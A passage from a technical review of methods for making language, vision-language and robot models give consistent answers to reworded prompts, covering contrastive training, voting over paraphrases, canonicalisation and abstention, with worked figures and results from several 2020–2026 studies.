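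*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) gives realistic starting values from short commands to software assistants. "Check email" and "send email" had a similarity of 0.91, although they require different actions. Two ways of asking for the same share price had a similarity of only about 0.65. The table uses these values for the untrained model. Its other values are invented, and τ is set to 0.05.

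| Model | Similarity to paraphrase | Similarity to hard negative | Similarity to unrelated question | Loss without hard negative | Loss with hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 5.2 |
| Registers only the word for fluid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 0.69 |
| Distinguishes the two conditions | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0000008 | 0.002 |

Without the hard negative, the untrained model has almost nothing to learn, and the model that cannot distinguish the lungs from the heart has the lowest loss. That model has learned to ignore a word that changes the correct answer. With the hard negative, the third model is clearly the best. The low temperature also matters, because at τ = 1 the loss with the hard negative would fall only from 1.08 for the untrained model to 0.81 for the third.

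### Visual question answering

*Contrast and Classify*, by Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), was an early application of contrastive learning to rephrased questions. They produced paraphrases by translating questions into another language and back, scored them with a sentence encoder, and kept three per question from those with a similarity of at least 0.95.

Their loss acts on the joint vector that the model computes from the image and question. It pulls together paraphrases of a question about the same image and, with less weight, other examples that have the same answer. The negatives all have different answers from the anchor. Some share its image, others have a similar question, and the rest are random. Training alternates between this loss and the usual loss for wrong answers, which worked much better than finishing the contrastive training first.

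On VQA-Rephrasings, which Le also used, the method raised a score for consistency across rewordings by 1.63 points over an already improved baseline. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose by 0.78 points. These gains are modest, and part of the training loss has little to do with wording, since it pulls together unrelated questions that share the answer "yes". The filter also favours paraphrases that the encoder already handles well, and Basu's email example suggests that a high similarity score does not guarantee the same meaning.

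### Fine-tuning CLIP on two kinds of paraphrase

CLIP learns from a contrastive loss in which an image and its caption form a positive pair. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) added pairs of texts. A language model first rewrote each web caption in plainer language, then paraphrased the result while avoiding its words. In one example, "reversible" became "can be flipped over".

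The image encoder stays frozen while the text encoder is trained on five million examples with three contrastive losses. One loss pulls together the image and the second paraphrase, another the caption and the first paraphrase, and the third the two paraphrases. All three act on CLIP's final vectors and use the other examples in the batch as negatives.

To test the result, they searched a set of photographs using 4,155 queries and a paraphrase of each, and measured how much the top ten results for each pair overlapped. The table also gives the correlation between the model's text similarities and human ratings, and the model's accuracy at classifying images.

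| Training | Overlap of top ten | Text similarity | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 67.2 | 65.1 | 63.4% |
| Images with captions | 68.9 | 68.7 | 63.7% |
| Images with captions and both paraphrases | 71.3 | 68.8 | 64.1% |
| Text pairs only | 70.5 | 74.5 | 56.7% |
| All three losses | 72.2 | 72.2 | 63.5% |

Matching images with captions and paraphrases, which is effectively data augmentation, accounts for 4.1 of the 5.0 points gained in overlap. Training on text pairs improved text similarity more than the image matching did. Without the image loss, however, the text encoder drifted away from the frozen image encoder, and classification got worse.

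Random batches will rarely contain near-identical captions with different meanings. Consistent with this, accuracy at telling "the dog is behind the tree" from "the tree is behind the dog" rose by only about one percentage point and stayed below 61% (chance is 50%). Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that larger batches improved classification and retrieval, but their largest held about 3,000 examples, compared with 32,000 in CLIP's original training.

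### Instruction-tuned language models

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, applied the idea to Alpaca, an early language model trained to follow instructions. In their method, CoIN, each positive has the same input and answer as the anchor but a reworded instruction. They first tried negatives from other tasks, but the model could already tell these from the anchor, so the loss quickly fell and robustness barely improved. They therefore switched to negatives with the same instruction as the anchor but a different input and answer.

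These negatives prevent the model from giving the same representation to every example that shares an instruction. They do not teach it that a small change to an instruction can reverse its meaning, because the instruction in the negative is unchanged. A pair such as "answer yes if the sentence is grammatical" and "answer yes if the sentence is ungrammatical" would teach this more directly.

CoIN applies the contrastive loss to the vector at the last token of the combined instruction, input and answer. It adds this loss to ordinary training on the answers and limits the loss's weight, because accuracy fell sharply when the weight was too high. Yan and colleagues tested the model on ten language-understanding datasets, using six instructions per dataset that it had not seen in training. The comparison model was trained on the same data without the contrastive loss.

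| Instructions | Ordinary training | CoIN |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Altered characters | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Replaced words | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random strings added | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrased | 67.9% | 69.4% |

The gain on paraphrased instructions was the smallest, at 1.5 points. Accuracy on unaltered instructions rose by 1.9 points, so the accuracy gap between the two widened slightly, from 1.3 to 1.7 points. But the standard deviation for paraphrased instructions fell from 11.8 to 10.6 points. The larger gains on damaged instructions are encouraging because CoIN trained only on paraphrases, but they are stronger evidence of general robustness to noise than of a better grasp of shared meaning.

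The choice of token may explain part of this. The positive always has the anchor's answer and the negative never does, so at the last token the model can satisfy the loss by encoding only the answer, not how the question led to it. When a user asks a question, the prompt contains no answer to encode. In an independent test, Sadrieh found that CoIN grouped examples by meaning at the answer token but barely did so at the end of the prompt.

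### Training agents and editing single layers

Aissi and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their loss to the prompt alone. They train the model to play the game by reinforcement learning and add a different kind of contrastive loss:

L = max(0, ‖z − z⁺‖² − ‖z − z⁻‖² + 1)

z is the vector for a situation in one format, z⁺ is the vector for the same situation in another format, and z⁻ is the vector for a different situation in the first format. The loss is zero when the squared distance from z to z⁻ exceeds the squared distance from z to z⁺ by at least 1. The z⁻ vectors are hard negatives for an untrained model because it places different situations in the same format very close together.

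The loss acts on the first token of the prompt. In a model with bidirectional attention, this token can attend to all the others. In GPT-Neo, a token normally attends only to earlier ones, so the researchers added a special token that can attend to the entire prompt. Averaging over all tokens and applying the loss in later layers both worked less well.

One training scheme used all four formats for reinforcement learning, while another of equal length used one format for reinforcement learning and all four only in the contrastive loss. Both were then tested in a fifth format.

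| Model | Success with four formats | Success with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 66% | 76% |

This is the clearest case in which contrastive training beat training on more wordings. Similarity between formats also rose above 0.8 in all three models, as the loss was designed to achieve. However, the fifth format reuses the introduction from the prose format, so it is not entirely new. The method was also less successful in a second game, where the model navigates a grid. The larger Flan-T5 averaged 82% success across the four training formats with the contrastive loss and 85% without it. GPT-Neo's performance still dropped when the prompt was in prose.

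Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, change only one layer of a model that writes computer code. Their method, CREME, starts with a single pair of prompts, one original and one altered. It uses activation patching to replace the altered prompt's internal states with the original's, one layer at a time, and selects the layer where this does most to help the resulting code pass its tests. It then adjusts one weight matrix in that layer to minimise

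L = ‖h_altered − h_original‖² + 0.1 · ‖h′_original − h_original‖²

averaged over tokens. The vector h_original comes from the model before editing, and the other two come from the edited model. The first term pulls the altered prompt towards the original, and the second keeps the original where it was. Sadrieh groups this method with contrastive ones, but it has no negatives, so nothing in the loss keeps prompts with other meanings at a distance.

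Liu and colleagues tested CREME on prompts whose alteration had lowered the success rate by at least 30 points. CodeLlama's success rate on one benchmark was 60.0% with the original prompts. Typing errors lowered it to 22.0%, and CREME raised it to 30.4%. Across 20 kinds of alteration, editing the model on one pair of original and altered prompts recovered an average of 30% of the loss on other prompts with the same kind of alteration. CREME worked best on typos and missing words and worst on rephrased sentences, where it recovered only 16% of the loss.

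The layers CREME selected were mostly in the middle or later part of the network, whereas Aissi and colleagues, and Sadanandan and Behzadan with MedGemma, had more success in early layers. CREME's selection procedure may favour late layers. Once it has replaced the states at every position, the remaining layers compute much the same thing whichever layer it edited, so several layers may tie. CREME then chooses the layer where the two prompts' states differ most, which could well be late. Selection still helped, since editing a random middle layer instead reduced the share recovered by about a fifth.

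*CDAE* (2026) describes a lighter approach that leaves a pretrained text encoder unchanged and trains a small network to refine its sentence vectors so that they stay stable when content words change. This cannot damage the encoder, but the small network cannot recover distinctions that the sentence vectors have already lost, for example if they no longer separate "pleural" from "pericardial".

### Contrastive and consistency losses compared

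A consistency loss needs only pairs of inputs that should have the same output, while a contrastive loss also needs pairs that differ. Kant and colleagues and Yan and colleagues use the answer labels to identify these, while Kim, Yoon and colleagues assume that everything else in the batch has a different meaning. That assumption is sometimes false. If a batch contains two captions for similar pictures of a couple on a street, the loss pushes their representations apart even though the captions mean nearly the same thing.

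Negatives prevent the kind of collapse that Sadanandan and Behzadan saw with a consistency loss alone. If a model gives every input the same vector, the contrastive loss with one negative is log 2, or 0.69, which is far from its minimum. But different vectors do not guarantee correct answers, because the part of the model that generates the answer can still produce the same answer from both. The methods for question answering, instruction following and game playing therefore all keep their usual task loss.

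A contrastive loss can bring two paraphrases' vectors close together without making the model give both the same answer. The margin between "yes" and "no" depends on one direction in the final vector, so two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can still fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A consistency loss acts directly on that boundary. The two losses have different weaknesses, so combining them looks attractive.

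Basu combined contrastive learning with a consistency penalty in a system that sorts users' commands by intent. The system used SetFit, which fine-tunes a small sentence encoder contrastively on a few labelled examples, here eight per intent. Basu added a penalty for different predictions on an example and an altered copy of it. With the penalty, average accuracy over five runs on eight intents from MASSIVE, a dataset of voice-assistant commands, went from 91.56% to 90.92%, and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%. Both changes are within the variation between runs, but training took 3.4 times as long.

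Basu argues that the extra penalty adds little because SetFit already pulls together all examples with the same intent. That is plausible for a classifier with a few well-separated categories. However, the altered copies were poor substitutes for paraphrases because Basu made them by swapping, deleting or repeating words. Deleting "off" from "turn off the lights", for example, changes the request.

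## Asking in several wordings and voting

Voting means asking a model the same question in several wordings and combining the answers. If each wording adds an error of its own, this should cancel part of the error. The method does not change the model and needs neither its weights nor labelled examples, so a hospital can use it with a model it rents through an interface.

For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, the procedure has three steps:

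1. Write K wordings of the question, usually with a language model, and check that they keep its meaning.
2. Put each wording to the model separately, with the same image.
3. Return the most common answer.

Asking a question in several wordings and taking the majority answer extends self-consistency, in which a language model answers one prompt several times, with some randomness, and the majority answer wins. An odd number of wordings prevents ties on yes/no questions, and a system can also decline to answer when no answer wins a clear majority.

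A robot's movements are lists of numbers, and two of them rarely match exactly, so counting doesn't work. Li and colleagues use the medoid instead, which is the action closest to all the others:

k* = argmin_k Σ_j d(A_k, A_j)

A_k is the action the model produces for wording k, and d is the distance between two actions. Taking the mean would be simpler but dangerous, because if one wording leads the gripper to approach a cup from the left and another from the right, averaging the two actions sends it straight into the cup. The medoid, by contrast, is always an action the model proposed.

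### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each of five wordings has a 70% chance of getting the right answer to a yes/no question, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

If each wording is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32% for the vote, so voting lowers accuracy. If each wording is right 70% of the time but they all share the same errors, accuracy stays at 70% however many wordings the system tries.

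Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard correction, by which N votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.5, five votes are worth 1.7, and no number of votes is ever worth more than two. But this formula describes how much the vote count fluctuates, which is not the same as how often the majority is right.

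The accuracy of voting depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Suppose that each wording is right 80% of the time on 80% of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 20%. The average is again 70%. Five votes raise accuracy to 94% on the first group and lower it to 16% on the second, which makes 79% overall. With more wordings, the total rises slightly above 80% and then settles back to it, because the vote ends up right on all of the first group and wrong on all of the second. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. Majority voting has a minimum error rate that extra voters can't reduce if something the voters share can push them below chance. Otherwise, correlated errors only slow the improvement.

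Voting tolerates more errors when a question has many possible answers. A correct answer with 40% of the votes still wins if the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the correct one needs more than half the votes.

Models can make the same mistake even when there are several wrong answers to choose from. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single model did better than a panel when language models evaluated text. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because finding the best model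 requires labelled questions. However, these votes came from different models. When one model answers several wordings, every answer comes from the same weights and training data, so the mistakes probably overlap more.

### Labelling text and checking proofs

The most favourable result with true paraphrases comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label large collections of text. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that gave the same instructions in different words, half of them formal and half conversational. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, used each prompt to sort 500 questions from the TREC dataset by type of answer, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the prompts.

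Liu then replaced single prompts with majority votes over 3, 5 or 10 prompts, and measured how often two votes produced the same label. For GPT-4o mini, agreement rose from 0.71 with single prompts to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. Accuracy rose by about 9%. From GPT-4o mini's average of 71.8%, that gain would bring a vote of ten roughly level with the best single prompt. This helps researchers who have no labelled data to find that prompt with.

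The figure of 0.95 probably makes the method look better than it is. If the groups of ten came from the same 20 prompts, any two groups would share five prompts on average, and would agree partly for that reason. Agreement also tends to rise under any kind of voting. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested software agents on requests in different languages, and let each agent vote over five runs of the same request. Agreement between languages rose by 0.053, but the paper doesn't count this as better handling of language, because voting also makes an agent more consistent within one language.

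Liu warns that voting can also settle on a wrong answer. In a second task, the models rated the truth of political statements on a six-point scale and chose the exact correct rating only about 30% of the time. If a model makes the same mistake under most wordings, voting produces that mistake more reliably, which Liu calls "stubborn consistency".

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found larger benefits from voting over different prompts. Their models judged whether proofs of olympiad problems were correct. Language models had written the proofs, and people had graded them. The system makes 12 calls for each proof. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a prompt for a different check, such as finding the first faulty step or testing whether every theorem's conditions hold. The system accepts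 a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

Naik and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. On one dataset, the system raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which three repeated judgements all agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

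Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse on both measures, even with a voting threshold chosen in hindsight. When the model was uncertain about a proof, all 12 calls gave unstable verdicts, and the vote count moved back and forth across the threshold. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt, so the benefit came from asking them separately.

This is good evidence that varied prompts produce less correlated errors than repeated ones, but it provides little evidence about paraphrases, because the seven special prompts set different tasks. A model told to check theorem conditions can catch a mistake that it would overlook when told to look for missing cases, whereas "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" set the same task. An AI coding agent had also refined the special prompts over 30 rounds against proofs with known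 grades, so this version of voting does need labels.

### Shared bias and random scatter

Li and colleagues asked whether paraphrases are good enough voters for a robot. They begin by splitting the error in each action into two parts:

A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k

Here a* is a correct action. The bias b_k is the error that wording k causes every time, and the scatter ε_k is random and averages to zero. If b̄ and ε̄ are the averages of these errors over K queries, the mean action misses the correct one by b̄ + ε̄. Its squared error is

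‖b̄‖² + 2 b̄ · ε̄ + ‖ε̄‖²

The middle term averages to zero because ε̄ does. In the last term, the products of scatter from different queries also average to zero if the queries are independent, which leaves

E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖b̄‖² + (1/K²) Σ_k E‖ε_k‖²

If every query has the same amount of scatter, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so four queries cut it to a quarter.

When a system samples one prompt repeatedly, every query has the same bias, so the first term stays fixed while the second shrinks, and voting can only help. With paraphrases, the first term depends on how the biases compare. Each bias can be written as b_k = β + δ_k, where β is common to all the paraphrases and δ_k is specific to paraphrase k. Averaging reduces the δ part if the wordings err in different directions, but it doesn't change β.

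For example, suppose a robot arm should move 10 cm. If five wordings produce movements of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 13 cm, the medoid is 10 and the vote works. If the wording from training produces 10 cm and four paraphrases produce 4, 5, 6 and 7 cm, the medoid is 6. The paraphrases all fall short, and together they outvote the only correct answer. (The formula describes the mean, but the medoid has to choose from the same candidates.)

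### Voting with OpenVLA

The second case is a real danger for OpenVLA because its developers fine-tuned it for each LIBERO suite on just ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task. Li and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Spatial, where every task is to move a black bowl that the instruction identifies by its position. They ran each method from the same 250 starting states. In the table, "all four" means the training instruction and three paraphrases.

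| What the robot executed | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| Medoid of four samples of the training instruction | 86.4% |
| One paraphrase, kept for the whole episode | 47.6% |
| One of all four instructions, drawn at random at every step | 66.4% |
| Medoid of all four instructions | 68.8% |
| Medoid of the three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| At each step, the paraphrase with the most confident action | 57.6% |
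| Medoid of four samples of one paraphrase | 58.0% |

A second run with the training instruction scored 83.6%, so differences of about two points mean little.

Voting over all four instructions was 16.8 points worse than using the training instruction alone. The medoid came from the training instruction in 28% of decisions, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. In the other 72%, the robot followed a paraphrase, which varied between decisions.

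The vote still did much better than one paraphrase, but choosing the central action seems to have contributed little to that. Drawing one of the four instructions at random at every step gave 66.4%, almost as much as the medoid. Under both methods a bad wording affects a few steps, whereas a robot given only one wording uses it for the whole episode, even if it is bad.

Users don't know the training instruction, so a vote among paraphrases alone is the more realistic test. It reached 53.2%, which is 32.4 points below the training instruction and 5.6 points above a single paraphrase, a gain that could be due to chance. Choosing the paraphrase for which the model gave its action tokens the highest probability did somewhat better, at 57.6%. But when Li and colleagues added the training instruction to the options, this method chose it in only 37% of decisions, so the model's confidence hardly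 distinguishes it from the paraphrases.

Voting over four samples of a single paraphrase did at least as well as voting over three different paraphrases. It scored 10.4 points more than the same paraphrase without sampling, so a paraphrase produces some scatter that a vote can remove. The remaining gap of 27.6 points is what the formula predicts if the paraphrases share a large bias. With the training instruction, there was little scatter to remove, and sampling made no clear difference.

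One author judged that a third of the study's paraphrases changed the task, so faulty paraphrases could have produced the same pattern. But voting lowered performance by 28 points on the two tasks whose paraphrases all passed that check, compared with 14 points on the other tasks. The 28-point figure is imprecise because it comes from 50 episodes, but it gives no reason to think that better paraphrases would have prevented the drop.

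Voting did less harm to the stronger OpenVLA-OFT, but brought it little benefit. On LIBERO-Goal, a vote that included the training instruction lowered success by 4.0 points. A vote among paraphrases alone scored 3.6 points higher than a single paraphrase, though this gain is uncertain with only ten tasks. It still scored 6.8 points lower than the training instruction. On LIBERO-Spatial, where rewording hardly affects this model, voting made no measurable difference. Adding a distracting mug to the scenes left more room for improvement, but the difference between 90.0% with voting and 88.6% without voting was within the noise.

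### Training the same robot on paraphrases

If voting across paraphrases works poorly because the model was trained on only one sentence per task, training it on more sentences should correct the cause. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA for 2,000 steps on its original LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, replacing each instruction with one of about 21 paraphrases of the same task. They also trained a control model in the same way with the original instructions, to separate the effect of the wordings from that of extra training. The MedGemma experiment had no such control.

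| Model | Training instructions | Paraphrases | Withheld paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OpenVLA | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

A paraphrase now changed success by +2.0 points relative to the training instruction, compared with −32.0 for the control. In a second training run, the changes were −2.0 and −36.8 points. Training took about an hour, and the robot needs only one query per decision. It still failed almost every time when given an instruction for another task, so it had not become robust by ignoring language.

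The withheld paraphrases were more conversational, with polite phrases and filler words that the training set lacked. The model handled them just as well. But they were also easier for the original OpenVLA, and the same language model wrote both sets. Typing errors and odd capitals, which the training also lacked, still lowered success by 6.8 points.

The method also worked on LIBERO-Goal, where it reduced the loss caused by rewording from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control lost 43.6. For OpenVLA-OFT, the loss fell from 10.4 points to zero. Success with the original instructions fell by 3.2 points, but it also fell by 2.8 in the control, so the extra training, not the paraphrases, probably caused the drop.

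Li and colleagues also added a symmetric KL consistency loss, but it brought no measurable improvement over the paraphrases alone. Qiang and colleagues had similarly found that enough paraphrases could replace such a loss, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the drop in performance from rewording was already close to zero.

Once the model had learned the paraphrases, voting no longer hurt performance. The medoid of four instructions scored 3.2 points above the training instruction, which is within the margin of error. The wordings now mostly led to similar actions, so voting had little to correct.

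### Selecting an action instead of voting

Asking in several wordings can still help if the system has a good way to choose among the results. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, trained a separate model, called a verifier, to score how well an action fits the camera image and the instruction. They used a contrastive loss on 20 million examples, with each example's recorded action as the positive and actions from other examples as the negatives.

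When the robot receives an instruction, a VLM looks at the scene and writes eight rewordings. At each decision, the robot model proposes five actions per rewording, and the verifier scores all 40 against the original instruction. The system picks the rewording with the best average score, then the best action for that rewording. Unlike a vote, this can choose an action that no other wording supports.

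On simulated tasks with instructions designed to make robots fail, the robot model π0 succeeded 41.5% of the time in familiar scenes and 29.7% in unfamiliar ones. Using one random rewording changed these figures to 42.3% and 28.7%, so rewording alone gave no useful improvement. The verifier raised success by about 16 points in familiar scenes and 31 in unfamiliar ones. Combining it with a version of π0 trained on rewordings gave 65.5% and 62.0%.

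The candidates must therefore have included many good actions that a random choice missed. Kwok and colleagues found direct evidence of this in 1,000 recorded robot movements. For each movement, they generated many candidates and measured how close the best candidate came to it. Rewording the instruction produced closer matches than sampling repeatedly from the same instruction, and combining the two produced the closest.

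These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the verifier adds information that a vote lacks, so it can identify a good action even when that action is in the minority. But adding a verifier gives up voting's main attraction, that it needs no training. Each verifier has a billion parameters, and the system runs three together.

### Where a vote should help

Voting should help when the model handles the different wordings about equally well, is right under most of them, and makes different mistakes under each. Large language models that have seen many ways of asking the same thing come closer to meeting these conditions than a robot trained on ten sentences. Liu's question-sorting task seems to meet them, since most prompts gave a reasonable result and no one could tell in advance which would do badly.

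Voting will probably fail when one wording is much better than the rest, or when the error comes from something that every wording shares. For example, if the model can't detect a small effusion on an X-ray, rewording the question won't help.

A low flip rate also limits how much voting can improve accuracy. MedGemma-4B had a pair-level flip rate of 6.7% on the Boston X-rays. If a hospital asks each question along with four paraphrases, the vote overturns the original answer only when at least three of the paraphrases get the opposite one. At that rate, the four paraphrases produce an average of 0.27 flips per question, so three or more flips can occur on at most 9% of questions. Accuracy could rise by nine points only if all the flips fell on those questions and the original answer to each was wrong, which is unlikely. The hospital would gain more in consistency, because a single odd wording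 would no longer decide the answer.

### The cost of extra queries

Li and colleagues timed OpenVLA-OFT on an A100, a data-centre GPU. One query took 101 milliseconds. Four instructions took 406 milliseconds when run one after another, and 301 when the software processed the image once for all of them. The shared run still took 2.98 times as long as one query because most of the computation is in the language model, which has to process every wording. Eight instructions took 5.78 times as long as one query.

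Each query to this model yields eight movements, so voting over four instructions reduces the rate from about 79 movements a second to 27. The original OpenVLA needs a new query for every movement, which leaves less time for the extra queries that voting requires.

The verifier adds only 8 milliseconds, but it needs many candidates to choose from. With the robot model π0.5 on a consumer GPU, producing and scoring 16 candidates took 453 milliseconds, and 32 took 873. The main experiments used 40. Writing the rewordings also takes time, but the system does this only once, before the robot starts to move.

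Cost matters less for work that can wait. Voting over ten prompts makes text labelling ten times as expensive, but Liu argues that it still compares well with paying people to label the text. A radiology department could send five wordings to a model in parallel and wait hardly any longer for the result, although it would pay for five queries.

### Rewriting the question into one form

Canonicalisation is a way to seek consistency with less computation than voting. It converts each question to a standard form before the model receives it. Sadanandan and Behzadan used the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", so "Can you see a pneumothorax?" becomes "Is pneumothorax present in this chest radiograph?". The model needs only one query, and a simple program can rewrite the question with almost no extra computation. Using a language model for the rewriting adds a second call.

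In PSF-Med, asking in several wordings and voting lowered MedGemma-4B's flip rate on the Boston X-rays from 15.6% to 12.4%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.6%. This removed about a fifth of the flips with very little effort, though clamping Feature 3818 removed nearly a third.

The number of flips that remained is surprising. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the model with greedy decoding, so the same question about the same image should always get the same answer. If every paraphrase had been rewritten as the same sentence, the flip rate would have been close to zero, so the rewritten questions must often have differed. One likely reason is that the template fixes the words around the finding but not its name, so "pleural effusion" and "pleural fluid" could still produce two questions. But synonyms caused relatively few flips in PSF-Med, so the program may also have failed to convert some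 of the sentence forms that cause more flips. A better rewriting step might prevent many more flips.

Rewriting can also change what the user asked. If a doctor asks "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?" and the program changes this to "Is pneumothorax present?", the doctor may take a correct "no" to the rewritten question to mean that the lung could have collapsed. PSF-Med is meant to leave out such pairs, so its accuracy figures can't show how often a rewriting program would make this mistake. A template can also drop details, such as "new" and "on the left" in "Is there a new effusion on the left?", because the standard question has no place for them.

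These errors are harder to notice than flips. A user who asks twice can catch a model contradicting itself, but a canonicalised system gives the same wrong answer both times. The choice of template also matters, because any weakness in the model's response to that one sentence affects every user. The best and worst of Liu's 20 prompts were 26 points apart in accuracy for GPT-4o mini and 36 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a poor template could lower accuracy substantially.

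If a robot has a fixed list of tasks, its software can replace each instruction with the most similar training sentence. Li and colleagues tested this by matching sentences on their three-letter sequences. The method found the right sentence for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases, but for only 75.7% of the restructured sentences in LIBERO-Spatial. The ten instructions in that suite are nearly identical apart from the bowl's position, so a rearranged sentence can easily resemble the wrong one. Comparing sentence vectors found the right match for only 62.9% of these restructured sentences.

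They measured only the matching and didn't run the robot. For the kind of paraphrase used in the voting experiment, the match on LIBERO-Spatial was right 85.7% of the time. If OpenVLA succeeded at its usual rate of 85.6% after a correct match and always failed after a wrong one, it would complete about 73% of its tasks. That is better than the 68.8% from voting over all four instructions, and it takes a single query. But matching works only if the user wants one of the ten tasks on the list. Given any other request, the robot would carry out the listed task with the nearest wording.

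## Abstaining when the answer depends on the wording

None of the defences so far removes every flip. A system that abstains tries to detect the answers most likely to be wrong, then declines to answer or passes the question to a person. If its answers to different wordings of a question split three to two, it treats the split as a sign that the majority answer may be wrong, whereas a voting system would return that answer.

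If a model's answer to a question depends on whether the user writes "effusion" or "fluid", the model probably has weak grounds for either answer, which is a reason to abstain. Like voting, abstention needs no retraining, and a hospital usually has someone who can handle the cases the model declines.

### Coverage, risk and the threshold

A system that can abstain gives each answer a score c and returns the answer only if c is at least some threshold t. Two numbers describe how well this works:

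coverage(t) = questions with c ≥ t / all questions

selective risk(t) = wrong answers with c ≥ t / questions with c ≥ t

Raising t lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers the risk too.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded five ways. All five answers agree on 80 questions, and the shared answer is right on 72 of them. The answers split on the other 20, and the majority answer is right on 10. Abstaining on those 20 questions raises accuracy from 82% to 90% but reduces coverage from 100% to 80%.

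The benefit of abstaining depends on what happens to the 20 declined questions. If nobody answers them, the system has avoided 10 errors and lost 10 right answers, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If they go to a radiologist who is right 95% of the time, the system and the radiologist together answer 91 of the 100 questions correctly.

The eight unanimous errors remain in either case, because no threshold on agreement can remove them. A model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows would make many such errors.

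To set the threshold, engineers need questions with known answers that were held out of training. They score the model's answers, compute the selective risk at each possible threshold, and choose the lowest threshold that meets their target. The observed risk is only an estimate. Eight errors in 80 answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 17%. To show that the rate is below 5%, engineers need at least 59 answers with no errors, and more if they tried several thresholds before choosing one.

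Conformal methods produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the model's own probabilities are. They first compute s = 1 − p for each of n held-out questions, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They then sort these values from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose value of 1 − p is no higher than the cutoff. On a yes/no question, the system can answer when the set contains exactly one option and abstain otherwise.

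This guarantee applies to all questions together, not to the answered ones alone. With α at 10%, a system that answers only half the questions could have all its misses in that half, which would make 20% of its answers wrong. Bounding the selective risk requires a calculation like the one with 59 answers.

Conformal methods also assume exchangeability, which means that the held-out and new questions are as alike as if they had been shuffled together and split at random. Paraphrasing can break this assumption. A hospital that sets its threshold on textbook questions loses the guarantee if it then receives conversational ones. Adding paraphrases to the held-out set helps if they resemble what users write, but different wordings of the same question are not independent cases.

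### Signals of an unreliable answer

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties of a confidence score. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if its value matches the observed accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Good ranking is enough for abstaining below a threshold set on held-out data, but calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability.

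Token confidence requires the least computation of any signal because it takes a single query, but the system must have access to the model's probabilities. In the pleural effusion example, MedGemma-4B's margins correspond to a confidence of 99.98% in "yes" for the original question and 65% in "no" for the paraphrase. With a threshold of 90%, the system would answer the original question and decline the paraphrase. It would no longer contradict itself, but the wording would still determine whether the user got an answer.

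Any model can state its confidence as a number when asked. Wang and Zhang warn that this number may reflect a learned style of communication and can change with the wording of the prompt, so it is a doubtful way to catch errors that come from wording.

Sampling a model several times with the same prompt shows how much its answers vary, but not whether the wording biases them. Comparing answers across paraphrases can reveal such a bias if the other wordings don't share it. Both methods require several queries per question.

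Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's outputs, on four language models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions.

### Rephrasing as a test of reliability

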